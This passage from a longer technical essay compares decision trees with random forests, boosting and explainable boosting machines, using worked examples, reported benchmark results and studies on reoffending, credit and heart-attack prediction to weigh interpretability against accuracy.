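The experiment also used ensembles rather than single trees. Averaging many trees smooths the steps they form along a slanted boundary, so a small, readable tree would probably lose more accuracy from rotation than a forest does.

### Rotation invariance and columns that mean something

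A learning method is rotation invariant if rotating the training and test data in the same way leaves its predictions unchanged. An ordinary neural network is nearly rotation invariant. Its first layer computes weighted sums of the columns, and rotating the weights with the data gives exactly the same sums. The starting weights are random, with all directions equally likely, so training on the rotated data leads to much the same predictions on average. A decision tree is not rotation invariant, because it tests one column at a time.

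A rotation-invariant method treats all directions in the data alike, so it ignores useful information about which columns belong together and which stand alone. Andrew Ng proved in 2004 that, in the worst case, the number of training cases such a method needs grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns. The method has to work out the original directions from the data before it can ignore the useless ones. A tree splits on the original columns, so it can leave out a useless one, although a greedy tree may still pick one by chance.

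*Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) measured this effect with two networks trained on images. Both classified 85 percent of new images correctly. When the researchers added columns of random noise, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 71 percent, while the other network, which is not rotation invariant, stayed at 85 percent. The ordinary network's weights on the noise were almost as large as its weights on the image.

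Useless columns are common in real tables. Grinsztajn and colleagues could remove up to half of the columns, starting with the least important, without much effect on the accuracy of boosted trees. Rotation mixes these columns into every new one. When they removed the less important half before rotating, the trees still lost accuracy, but less than with all the columns included. Useless columns therefore explain part of the loss, and the rest probably comes from the useful columns losing their separate meanings.

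The electricity data suggest why it matters that each column has a separate meaning. Using the two most important columns, a random forest with standard settings was right 85 percent of the time and a simple neural network 80 percent. The forest had learned an irregular pattern along the date column. A tree can follow such a pattern with a series of thresholds on the date, but after rotation no column contains the date by itself. The network had trouble even without rotation, because networks tend to learn smooth patterns. Rotation invariance is therefore only part of the reason that trees were ahead.

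People usually choose columns because each records something they care about. They also base many decisions on thresholds for these quantities, such as a minimum age or an income limit, and these thresholds create boundaries parallel to the axes. When a combination of quantities matters, the table often already has a column for it. For instance, body mass index combines weight and height, so a tree can use both with one question.

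### Adding derived columns

Adding a useful combination of columns to a table as a new column gives a tree the benefit of a more complicated split while keeping the question readable. Suppose a lender records whether a customer missed a payment in each of the last twelve months, and customers who missed at least three usually default. A tree that asks about one month at a time needs 286 leaves to express this rule exactly, while a tree that can use a column for the number of missed payments needs two.

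Heaton (2017), in *An Empirical Analysis of Feature Engineering for Predictive Modeling*, tested which derived quantities models can learn from the original columns. Heaton generated ten datasets, each with a derived quantity as the outcome, such as a difference, a ratio or a count. Random forests and boosted trees learned simple differences and ratios, but failed to learn how many of 50 yes/no columns were "yes". Neural networks learned the count but failed on simple ratios. None of the models learned a ratio of two differences.

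These results are only a rough guide, because Heaton counted any mean squared error above 0.05 as a failure, whatever the scale of the outcome. A model could pass with 30 percent of the variance unexplained when predicting the difference, but with only about 0.02 percent unexplained when predicting the count, which ran up to 50. Heaton also tested ensembles of 100 trees, and a small tree can approximate much less on its own, so even differences and ratios are worth adding as inputs to a readable model.

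A program can search for useful combinations too. *Regression Trees Know Calculus* (2024) fits a tree, uses it to estimate the directions in which the outcome changes fastest, and adds weighted sums along those directions as new columns. On eight datasets with numerical outcomes, this reduced the typical error of a depth-four tree by 0.6 to 45 percent, with a median of 11 percent. Adding random weighted sums never reduced it by more than 3 percent, so the gain came from the choice of directions rather than the extra columns. But a split on a learned sum of many columns is no easier to explain than any other oblique split.

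Anyone with a table can check whether the shape of the splits is costing accuracy:

1. Build a small tree, for example of depth four, on the recorded columns and estimate its accuracy by cross-validation.
2. List a few combinations that somebody in the field would recognise, such as debt divided by income, this year's sales minus last year's, or the total number of hospital visits.
3. Add them as columns and build the tree again, with the same depth limit and the same division of the data.
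4. Repeat both steps with several random divisions, to see whether any improvement is larger than the usual variation.

Analysts should choose the combinations before looking at the outcomes. In tests that leave out one of the eight loan applicants at a time, the original two-question tree gets five right, and a tree with "income plus age" as a third column gets at least seven. A fair test of the new column would need new applicants, because the idea for it came from looking at all eight outcomes, including the one each test was supposed to hide.

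If sensible combinations of columns improve the small tree, the original columns were making it approximate a slanted boundary with a series of single-column splits. The better tree is still readable. If the combinations don't help, the right one may be missing from the list, or the loss of accuracy may have a different cause.

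## One tree against a forest on ten datasets

Averaging many trees reduces the instability of a single tree, which adding better columns does little to fix. The best-known measurement of how much accuracy averaging adds is in *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001), which compares one CART tree with one random forest on each of ten datasets. The table gives the share of new cases that each model misclassified.

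| Dataset | Features | Classes | One tree | Forest | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 256 | 10 | 17.1% | 6.2% | 10.9 |
| Printed letters | 16 | 26 | 12.4% | 3.4% | 9.0 |
| Glass | 9 | 6 | 30.4% | 22.0% | 8.4 |
| Satellite images | 36 | 6 | 14.8% | 8.6% | 6.2 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 2 | 11.2% | 5.5% | 5.7 |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 2 | 5.9% | 2.9% | 3.0 |
| Soybean | 35 | 19 | 8.6% | 5.7% | 2.9 |
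| DNA | 60 | 3 | 6.2% | 3.9% | 2.3 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 2 | 25.3% | 24.2% | 1.1 |
| Shuttle | 9 | 7 | 0.062% | 0.007% | 0.055 |

For the five datasets with fewer than 1,000 cases each, Breiman held back a random tenth of the data, repeated this 100 times and averaged the errors. The other five came with separate test sets. The forest was more accurate on all ten datasets, but by very different amounts. On the shuttle data it removed eight ninths of the errors, but this was a drop from nine errors to one in 14,500 test cases. On the diabetes data, the difference amounts to about eight people in 768.

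Two other opaque models had lower error than the forest on the digits. A neural network designed specifically for that dataset had an error of 5.1 percent, and a support vector machine, which fits one flat boundary to products of the features, had 4.1 percent. The single tree's error was 13 points higher than the support vector machine's.

Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. The trees' A+ came from his experience in the late 1970s, when he showed a group of Colorado judges a large tree about delays in criminal cases. One split singled out District N, and on the way out he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." Nobody could have reacted like that to a vote of 100 trees. Breiman concluded that accuracy generally requires more complex methods, and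 he called the conflict between accuracy and interpretability the Occam dilemma. He advised going for accuracy first and then trying to understand the model.

### Why averaging helps

Breiman found that removing a random 2 or 3 percent of the training data could produce quite a different tree with almost the same test error. This is a problem for anyone who wants to interpret the tree, but it is useful for prediction, because combining trees that make different mistakes can reduce the overall error.

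*Variance* measures how much a prediction for one case changes from one training sample to another. Suppose each tree's prediction has variance σ², and the predictions of any two trees have correlation ρ. The variance of the average of B trees is the average of all B² covariances between them. B of these are a tree's covariance with itself, σ², and the other B(B − 1) are ρσ². The variance of the forest's prediction is therefore

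ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B,

which is the formula in *Decorrelation, Diversity, and Emergent Intelligence* (2026).

Suppose a single tree's estimate of an applicant's chance of default has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so σ² is 0.04, and ρ is 0.3. With 100 trees, the variance is 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.7 × 0.04/100 = 0.0123, a standard deviation of 11 points. With 1,000 trees it is 0.0120, which is still 11 points. Adding trees shrinks only the second term, which is already very small at 100 trees. Reducing ρ to 0.1 helps much more, lowering the standard deviation with 100 trees to 6.6 points.

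A random forest reduces ρ in two ways. The program builds each tree on a random sample of the cases, drawn with replacement (bagging). It also considers only a few randomly chosen features at each split, so that one strong feature cannot be at the top of every tree. In simulations for *Understanding Random Forests* (2014), choosing from fewer features made the trees less alike and lowered the variance, but it raised the bias, the error that remains after averaging over all possible training samples.

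Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *When do Random Forests work?*, studied when choosing features at random improves predictions. They compared full random forests with bagging alone on simulated data with a numeric outcome. Choosing features at random lowered the variance at every noise level they tried and almost always raised the bias. It helped when variance was the larger part of the error, as with noisy outcomes or correlated features. When they added many irrelevant features, bagging alone tended to do better, which makes sense because a random handful of features may then contain nothing useful to split on.

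### Averaging staircases

Averaging also helps with slanted boundaries. The staircase tree for the diagonal of a square, with strips 0.2 wide, has an error of 5 percent. If we build many such trees and shift each one's strips sideways by a different random amount, their boundary heights at any given x are spread evenly from 0.1 below the diagonal to 0.1 above it. The majority vote changes at the median of these heights. With 101 trees, the median is typically within 0.01 of the diagonal, and the error of the vote is about 0.8 percent.

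The forest's boundary is still a staircase, but with much finer steps. The 101 trees have 505 vertical cuts between them, so a single tree with the same boundary would need about 1,000 leaves. Growing that tree directly from 1,000 training cases would leave about one case per leaf. Each tree in the forest has about 12 leaves, with an average of more than 80 cases per leaf. The forest gets its fine steps by overlapping the coarse steps of these trees, so it never has to estimate anything from a single case.

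If all the trees put their steps in the same places, ρ is 1 and the vote is no better than one tree. Real trees are built from overlapping samples, so their steps partly coincide and a real forest gains less than the example suggests.

Whether to call this a reduction in variance or in bias depends on the definition. The misfit of one staircase counts as variance if the positions of the steps are treated as random, and as bias if each tree's steps are taken as given, in which case averaging reduces bias too. *Exogenous Randomness Empowering Random Forests* (2024) derives a smaller squared bias for a forest than for a single tree in the model it studies, while the older textbook result is that the two are equal. Revelas and colleagues point out that researchers don't agree on how to calculate bias or variance, so such results can conflict without any of them being wrong.

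### Boosting as a sum of small corrections

The eight loan applicants are enough to show two rounds of boosting, with default coded as 1 and repayment as 0:

1. The program starts by predicting the average, 0.5, for everyone. The errors are +0.5 for the four defaulters and −0.5 for the four repayers.
2. It fits a one-question tree to these errors. The best question is "income below 30", with an average error of +0.5 for those below and −0.3 for the rest.
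3. It adds only half of each average to the predictions, which become 0.75 and 0.35. The fraction it adds is the learning rate.
4. It calculates the errors again. The largest is now 0.65, for F, the young applicant with a good income who defaulted.
5. It fits another one-question tree to the new errors. The best question is now "age below 25", which isolates F.

After the second correction, the predictions are 0.70 for A, B and C, 0.68 for F and 0.30 for the four repayers. If predictions above 0.5 count as defaults, all eight are correct. Classification programs usually add up log odds instead of probabilities, so that the total always corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1, but the procedure is otherwise the same.

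Real programs use much lower learning rates and hundreds or thousands of trees. A lower learning rate shrinks each tree's correction, which Gabidolla and Carreira-Perpiñán (2022) describe in *Pushing the Envelope of Gradient Boosting Forests via Globally-Optimized Oblique Trees* as essential for accuracy on new cases. The trees are usually shallow. XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, limits them to a depth of six by default. Even so, a person can't read a thousand trees of depth six, because each one can use a different combination of features.

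### An ensemble that a person can read

The loan example avoids this problem because each tree used only one feature, so the whole model fits on a score sheet. Everyone starts at 0.50. An income below 30 adds 0.25 and a higher one subtracts 0.15. An age below 25 adds 0.33 and a higher one subtracts 0.05. Applicant F gets 0.50 − 0.15 + 0.33 = 0.68. Adding 500 more trees about income and 500 about age would make the sheet longer, but it would still have only one list for each feature.

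The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, uses this idea. *InterpretML* (2019), which introduced a software package that includes the EBM, describes how it is trained. The program cycles through the features. On each turn, it fits a small tree to the current errors using only one feature and adds a very small part of that tree to the model. Because the steps are so small, the order of the features hardly matters. With large steps, if two features were closely related, such as income and rent, the model would attribute the effects of both to whichever came first.

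All the trees for one feature add up to a single curve made of flat steps, as *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023) explains. The curve for age shows how much each age adds to the predicted risk, whatever the patient's other measurements are. The program can also add terms for pairs of features, which *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) suggests showing as heatmaps. It ranks all the pairs and, according to *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023), keeps the best ten by default. Every feature gets its own curve, useful or not, so a model of ten features has ten curves and ten heatmaps. A model of 300 features has 300 curves, which few people would call readable.

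### Why a sum of curves handles slanted boundaries

An EBM uses only axis-aligned splits, yet it approximates a slanted boundary with far fewer steps than a single tree needs leaves. In the problem with ten features, the class depends on whether the first five add up to less than the other five. If each feature is divided into k equal intervals, the EBM's sum of ten curves needs one step per interval, or 10 × k steps in all. The height of each step can be the middle of its interval, negated for the first five features. A tree that uses the same intervals needs a leaf for every combination of intervals, or k¹⁰ leaves.

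With unlimited data, the two models have the same error. Both use only the interval each feature falls in, and for every combination of intervals, the sum of the midpoints gives the majority class, apart from ties. The errors below come from the same rough calculation that gives an error of about 18 percent for the tree with 1,024 leaves.

| Intervals per feature | Steps in the sum of curves | Leaves in the tree | Error of both |
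|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 1,024 | 18% |
| 4 | 40 | about 1 million | 9% |
| 35 | 350 | about 3 quadrillion | 1% |

With d features that matter equally, the sum needs d × k steps and its error is roughly 1/(3k), whatever d is. A tree can save some leaves by placing its last cuts exactly on the boundary, but the number of leaves still grows like k^(d−1), which is exponential in d. The sum also makes much better use of the data. With 2,000 training cases and 35 intervals, about 57 cases determine the height of each step, while almost every leaf of the tree would be empty.

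This depends on each feature having the same effect whatever the values of the others. On the two-by-two chessboard, a high x makes "odd" more likely when y is low and less likely when y is high. The two effects cancel, so the best curves for x and y are both flat. A single pair term for x and y fixes this, because its heatmap can give each of the four squares its own value.

Pair terms also fail if the class depends on whether an odd number of three features are high. Knowing two of the features then gives no information about the class, so the best-fitting curves and heatmaps are all flat, and the model gives each class a probability of 50 percent. A tree of depth three with eight leaves classifies every case correctly, though a greedy program would have trouble finding it. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes that EBMs can include terms for three features but calls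 them typically unnecessary. The software does not draw these terms in its overview of the model, so adding them makes the model harder to read.

A sum of points can express many rules about three features without an interaction term. If a drug is dangerous only for patients who are old, have kidney disease and take a second medicine, each condition can add one point, with a warning at three points. The sum fails when the effect of one feature reverses depending on two others, which is probably much rarer.

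### Oblique splits inside an ensemble

Gabidolla and Carreira-Perpiñán constructed a problem to show that oblique splits can still matter in an ensemble, even though averages and sums of ordinary trees can already follow a slanted line. They divided images of handwritten digits into four quarters and compared the total ink in the two diagonally opposite pairs. An image belonged to the first class if either total exceeded the other by a fixed amount. One tree with two levels of oblique splits, trained with TAO (the program that repeatedly revises a whole tree), misclassified 0.96 percent of new images. XGBoost did much worse, even with 1,000 trees of depth up to 40.

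A sum of curves would not help with this problem, because more ink in one pixel can push an image towards the first class or away from it, depending on which pair of quarters is already darker. Squaring the difference between the two pairs of quarters turns the rule into a sum of terms for single pixels and pairs of pixels. But 784 pixels form 306,936 pairs, and an EBM includes ten pairs by default.

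They then used TAO to train the trees in a boosted ensemble and compared it with boosting programs that use single-feature splits. The table gives the lowest error on new cases for each kind.

| Dataset | Single-feature splits | Oblique splits with TAO |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, pixels | 1.62% | 1.55% |
| Digits written with a pen on a tablet | 3.31% | 2.00% |
| Images in 100 classes, neural network features | 30.15% | 26.64% |
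| Documents in 20 classes | 19.78% | 16.65% |
| Documents in two classes | 3.05% | 2.12% |

On the pen-written digits, 30 oblique trees were more accurate than 10,000 ordinary ones. A single oblique tree with about 60 leaves had an error of 3.15 percent, about the same as the best ordinary ensemble. On the pixel images, the oblique ensemble used 11 times as many adjustable numbers to gain 0.07 points. On four of five datasets with numerical outcomes, oblique splits lowered the typical error by less than 3 percent. On the fifth, which came from CT scans, they lowered it by almost two thirds.

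How a program finds its splits matters as much in an ensemble as in a single tree. SPORF, a forest program that chooses oblique splits greedily, had an error of 2.89 percent on the pixel images, much higher than that of the ordinary boosted trees. TAO's developers ran the comparison themselves, which is a common weakness, but they tuned only their competitors' learning rates, because TAO is much slower to train.

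Oblique splits should help most on images and documents, which have hundreds or thousands of features that each mean little alone. In *Oblique Bayesian Additive Regression Trees*, Nguyen, Yee and Deshpande (2025) tested 40 datasets, mostly ordinary tables. They started from BART, which adds up about 200 small trees, as boosting does, but keeps revising all of them at random and averages the predictions of many versions of the ensemble. Their oblique version proposes random weighted sums of a few features as splits and tends to keep those that improve the fit.

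On the 18 datasets with numerical outcomes, oblique BART had the lowest average error in the main comparison, at 0.297 times the error of always predicting the average outcome. XGBoost had 0.299 and ordinary BART 0.316. On the 22 classification datasets, oblique BART had the lowest average accuracy in that comparison, 84.6 percent, while the best method, a variant of random forests, had 86.7 percent. The researchers tuned the other methods but not their own, so these results may slightly understate its performance. They advise against replacing ordinary BART entirely, which is right given the mixed results. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Breiman's version of random forests with random weighted sums had reduced errors by only 2 to 3 percent.

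One of the artificial tests used a two-by-two chessboard, turned by various angles. Oblique BART did better than ordinary BART even when the board was upright and every boundary was parallel to an axis. This is probably because only an oblique first split can begin to separate the dark squares from the light ones.

### Rewriting a forest as one tree

A forest's thresholds divide the feature space into boxes, and the forest gives the same prediction everywhere within a box. A single tree can therefore reproduce any forest exactly if it is large enough.

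In the worst case, a single tree needs far more leaves than the forest whose predictions it reproduces. Suppose a forest consists of 11 trees that each test one feature, all different, and predicts by majority vote. The forest has 22 leaves in total. A single tree has to keep testing features until six votes agree, and it needs 924 leaves to cover all the ways this can happen. For a forest of 21 such trees, the single tree needs 705,432 leaves.

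Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, showed that finding the smallest tree equivalent to a forest is NP-hard, as is checking that a given tree is equivalent. They solved the problem for forests of ten trees, each with a depth of at most three, by applying dynamic programming to blocks of these boxes. They chose six datasets on which such forests were significantly better than a single CART tree.

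On average, the forests had 51 leaves in total. The equivalent tree with the smallest depth had 567 leaves, and the one with the fewest leaves had 227. Most of these leaves were useless, because an exact copy must also reproduce the forest's predictions for combinations that no training case has, or that can't occur at all, such as a pregnant man. Removing every split that had training cases on only one side shrank the smallest-depth trees from an average of 567 leaves to 33.

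| Dataset | Forest, total leaves | Exact copy | After pruning | Accuracy, forest | Accuracy, pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 36 | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 47 | 120 | 31 | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| Credit (FICO) | 47 | 71 | 16 | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| Pulsars (HTRU2) | 43 | 20 | 13 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Diabetes | 54 | 460 | 79 | 74.6% | 75.0% |
| Wheat seeds | 56 | 451 | 22 | 79.0% | 79.0% |

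The pruned tree no longer matches the forest everywhere, but it was about as accurate on new cases. For the credit data, one tree with 16 leaves was about as accurate as a forest of ten trees. These forests were tiny, though. Breiman grew 50 or 100 trees, and forests usually have no depth limit, so they have far more thresholds to combine. The computing time also grows exponentially with the number of features. A faster method could handle 50 features, but its exact copies of the forest had 20 percent more leaves on average.

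### Whether the B belongs to trees or to CART

Rudin objects that Breiman based his B for trees' predictive accuracy on CART, whose greedy search can miss an accurate, readable tree. Modern computers can search for a better tree, which was not feasible in 1984.

The table of ten datasets helps show how much of the losses this explains. Optimal trees beat greedy ones by an average of one to two percentage points at the same depth. A gain of that size would close the whole gap between tree and forest on diabetes (1.1 points) and most of the gap on DNA (2.3 points), but would leave about seven of the nine points on letters and about nine of the 11 on digits. This is only a rough guide, because the average comes from datasets with two classes and the gain on a particular dataset can be much larger.

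On the letter dataset, an optimal tree of depth four has at most 16 leaves, too few to predict all 26 letters. Even TAO's much larger axis-aligned tree, with an error of 13.6 percent, did no better than Breiman's CART tree, and its oblique tree still had almost three times the forest's error. Better search and better splits together therefore recover less than half of the accuracy lost by using a single tree, and the forest's remaining advantage probably comes from averaging. This doesn't contradict Rudin's argument, which is about data with noisy outcomes, because the labels of printed letters have little noise.

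The rewritten forests support Rudin on the kind of data the argument is about. Vidal and colleagues picked datasets on which CART did worse than a small forest. On the reoffending, credit and diabetes data, a single tree matched the forest, so a good tree existed that CART had not found. The credit tree is small enough for most people to take in, but the diabetes tree is too large, with 79 leaves.

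Breiman had heard a similar objection at the time. Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring at Fair Isaac, wrote in a published comment that readable models could be very accurate, and recommended medium-sized trees with a sum of curves in each leaf. Rudin recounts that on one of the company's datasets, a readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman answered that the company's method was an exception. His ten datasets could not have settled the matter, because half came from images, radar or other sensors and none was about lending.

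## Reoffending, loan default and heart disease: data with noisy outcomes

Two defendants with the same age and criminal record can behave differently after release, and a model that uses only age and record cannot predict both outcomes correctly. This kind of label noise is common in criminal justice, lending and medicine, the fields in which Rudin expects readable models to lose little or no accuracy. Comparisons on reoffending, loan default and heart attacks mostly support this expectation, but they differ in how strong the opaque models were and in what counted as readable.

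### Reoffending in Broward County

COMPAS is a commercial program that gives US courts a score from 1 to 10 for a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica published the records of people it had scored in Broward County, Florida. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues used 6,907 of these records in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) to predict who would face a new charge within two years. Since 46 percent of the defendants did, always predicting "no" would be right 54 percent of the time.

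Their program, CORELS, builds rule lists, in which the first rule that applies to a person decides the prediction. It uses branch and bound, as GOSDT does, to prove that no other list made from the same conditions has a lower sum of training error and a penalty for each rule. With the penalty they chose, each rule had to prevent about 31 errors among some 6,200 training cases. In most of the ten rounds of cross-validation, the best list was this one or very similar:

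1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

A rule list is a kind of decision tree. If each question tests only one feature, this list becomes a tree with six leaves and a depth of four.

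The rule lists predicted 66.5 percent of new cases correctly, and COMPAS predicted 66.0 percent correctly if medium and high scores count as predictions of a new charge. Random forests, support vector machines and AdaBoost, an early boosting program, did not differ significantly from the rule lists either. When the researchers allowed only age and prior offences, the rule lists were again about as accurate as COMPAS, and all ten rounds produced the same list. That list predicts a new charge for anyone with more than three prior offences and for anyone under 25 with two or three.

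This test could have missed a small advantage for the opaque models. Angelino and colleagues left those programs at their default settings and gave them age and prior offences only as ranges. The sample size of 6,907 people also limits the precision. If two models disagree about 15 percent of those people, their accuracies must differ by about 0.9 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

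Julia Dressel and Hany Farid got a similar result with a weighted sum in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018). Their model used only age and the number of past convictions. According to Chicago Booth, it did slightly better than COMPAS, which was right about 65 percent of the time. Dressel told Route Fifty (2018) that they had expected more data or a more complex classifier to improve accuracy, but they kept getting about 65 percent.

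Stronger competitors than COMPAS are possible, because COMPAS was a finished product, while the simple models learned from people in the same county. *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* (Bansak, 2018) compared logistic regression with boosted trees trained on the same seven features. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the 95 percent interval for accuracy was 65.0 to 70.3 percent for logistic regression and 65.7 to 71.0 percent for boosted trees. Much of the width of these intervals comes from which defendants happen to be in the test set, which affects both models, so the overlap does not prove that the models are equally good. A second analysis with a fixed test set gave 67.2 to 69.4 percent for logistic regression and 67.2 to 69.7 percent for boosted trees. Boosting therefore seems to add between 0 and 0.7 percentage points.

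Bansak also reports that majority votes among 20 people recruited online, with no special training, were correct for 67.0 percent of the defendants. The four-line list, the ensemble of trees and these votes are all right about two thirds of the time, so the recorded features are probably what limits accuracy.

Accuracy is a coarse measure, though. Lin, Jung and colleagues also looked at rearrest for violent crime in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020). Only 11 percent of the defendants were rearrested for a violent crime, so a model that predicts "no" for everyone is 89 percent accurate, the same as COMPAS and a logistic regression model. To compare models on such data, researchers often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who reoffended than to a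 randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A small tree is at a disadvantage on this measure. The tree version of the rule list can sort defendants into at most six risk groups, while boosted trees can give almost everyone a different score. The coarser grouping doesn't matter to a court that only needs a yes or no, but it might matter to an agency that only has enough supervisors for the riskiest tenth of offenders.

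### Loan default

The usual test case for lending is a table of about 10,000 home equity lines of credit (HELOC), which the credit-scoring company FICO released for a 2018 competition in explainable machine learning. The task is to predict which borrowers will fall seriously behind on their payments. On this data, Vidal and colleagues' pruned tree with 16 leaves matched a forest, at 69.7 percent accuracy. But the forest had only ten shallow trees, so the tie is weak evidence of how the tree would compare with a well-tuned boosting program or a neural network.

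For comparisons with stronger competing models, Rudin cites two 2022 studies as evidence that newer FICO data show no tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability. Rudin co-wrote both, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

Hoadley's older work at the company supports the same conclusion. Hoadley's readable scorecard beat a neural network. Hoadley also tried to improve the scorecard with adjustments for particular groups of customers, which would have captured interactions between features. None of these adjustments improved its performance on the test sample. Hoadley also found that all the models with 27 to 36 features performed equally well on that sample.

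### Heart attacks in a national survey

The largest of these comparisons has a much stronger set of opaque models. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) used 442,067 people's answers to a 2022 US telephone survey. The models had to identify the 5.7 percent who said they had ever been diagnosed with a heart attack. The main comparison used 37 features, such as age, weight, smoking and general health. The table gives the average AUROC of eight of the ten models over five random splits of the data.

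| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| TabICL (tabular foundation model) | 0.8440 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8439 |
| Neural network | 0.8432 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.8430 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8430 |
| Random forest | 0.8407 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8405 |
| TabPFN v2 (tabular foundation model) | 0.8395 |

The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up one curve per feature and some terms for pairs of features, scored within 0.0010 of the best model. In 1,000 pairs, each made up of one person who has had a heart attack and one who hasn't, the EBM would rank about one more pair in the wrong order than the best model would.

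Before the experiment, the researchers decided to treat differences of up to 0.005 as unimportant. They called two models equivalent if the 90 percent confidence interval for their difference lay entirely between −0.005 and 0.005. The EBM was equivalent to eight of the nine other models. The exception was TabPFN v2, which did worse than the EBM, with a confidence interval for the difference that extended to 0.0053. TabPFN v2 used samples of 10,000 people, while TabICL used all 265,240 in the training data.

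CatBoost was ahead of the EBM by no more than about 0.0015, but it led on four of the five sets of features that Bin Tareaf and colleagues tried, and again on the 2023 survey. Their conclusion that they lost "nothing measurable" by using a transparent model is therefore slightly too strong.

The choice of features mattered far more than the choice of model. Adding two features, a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest scan, raised every model's AUROC by about 0.05, 50 times the difference between the EBM and TabICL. Many earlier studies had included these features and reported scores near 0.89. But doctors often make such a diagnosis or order a scan because of heart trouble they already know about, so these features do little to help find people who don't know they are ill.

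None of the ten models was a single tree, so the study supports additive models but provides little evidence about single trees. The random forest did worse than the EBM, and a single small tree usually does worse than a forest. Logistic regression came within 0.0035 of the best model, which suggests that the effects of most of the risk factors are additive. A tree of depth five can use at most five of the 37 risk factors for each person, whereas an additive model can use them all.

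### How noise shrinks the gaps

Suppose a model predicts the true class correctly with probability a, but each recorded label is wrong with probability r, independently of everything else. The model's prediction matches the recorded label if the model is right and the label is correct, which has probability a(1 − r), or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)r. The measured accuracy is the sum,

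a(1 − 2r) + r.

The accuracy gap between any two models is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2r, where r is the share of labels that are wrong. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a perfect model would score 75 percent. Models with accuracies of 95 and 90 percent would score 72.5 and 70 percent, so the gap between them would fall from 5 points to 2.5.

Noise in the training labels can also make the more complex model worse. Wrong labels have little effect on a simple model that predicts the majority class in large groups, because they rarely change the majority. A model flexible enough to reproduce each training label, and to predict the same label for similar new cases, also reproduces the errors. The formula then applies to it twice, once for the training labels and once for the test labels.

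| Wrong labels | Simple model | Complex model, unaffected by training noise | Complex model that copies training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| 10% | 82% | 86% | 79% |
| 25% | 70% | 72.5% | 61% |
| 40% | 58% | 59% | 52% |

Well-tuned boosting programs and forests average over many cases, so they should be much closer to the third column than to the fourth. This fits the results on reoffending and heart attacks, where the opaque models did as well as the readable ones or slightly better.

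Each defendant has some probability p of facing a new charge, which differs from person to person, rather than a correct answer that is sometimes randomly flipped. The better prediction is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger, and the other prediction is less likely to be right by |2p − 1|. If two models disagree on only a tenth of the defendants, and p is between 45 and 55 percent for all of those, the models' accuracies can differ by at most one percentage point. Much of what a complex model learns about such borderline people, even if true, hardly affects its accuracy.

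### From noise to many good models, and from those to a simple one

The shrinking gap explains why the scores are close, but not why one of the good models should be simple. In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), Semenova, Rudin and Parr tried to explain this with the Rashomon effect, Breiman's term for the way many different models often fit the same data about equally well, as Hoadley's scorecards did. Breiman took the name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains all models of a given kind whose error is within a small margin of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models of that kind that are in the set.

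Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, added the role of noise. Together with Rudin's later summary, the argument runs as follows:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error less reliable. With an error rate of e, the variance of the error on a single case is e(1 − e), which is 0.05 for an error rate of 5 percent and 0.20 for one of 27.5 percent. On 1,000 cases, the typical chance deviation in the measured rate doubles from 0.7 to 1.4 points.
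2. Training data are then a poorer guide to which model is best, so a program that chooses among very many complex models overfits more.
3. An analyst who sees this in cross-validation switches to a simpler kind of model, for instance trees of depth four instead of ten.
4. Among simpler models, a larger share is close to the best. Semenova, Chen and colleagues proved a result of this kind for decision trees, and on 19 datasets they found that the Rashomon ratio fell as trees and linear models became more complex. Extending a good small tree with further splits can produce many bad larger trees, while extending a bad one seldom produces a good one.
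5. If the set of good models is large, it probably includes some that are simpler still.

The last step assumes that every complex model has a simple model close to it, meaning that the two models' predictions differ on no more than a certain share of cases. A large Rashomon set is likely to contain some good models together with every model that close to them. Those nearby models include at least one simple model, which is also good because every model in the set is good.

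If a small tree makes the same prediction as a near-best complex model in 98 percent of cases, its error rate can be at most two percentage points higher. Random noise in the labels lowers this limit. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, each disagreement can add only half as much to the expected error, so the difference is at most one point.

The assumption can fail badly for trees. In the problem with ten features and one slanted boundary, a tree with 1,024 leaves still has an error of about 18 percent, even with unlimited data. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, its accuracy is 66 percent, compared with 75 percent for the right oblique split. The noise halves the gap from about 18 points to nine, but no small axis-aligned tree would do better than 66 percent. A sum of ten curves would approximate the boundary well, so whether a good simple model exists can depend on the kind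 of model considered.

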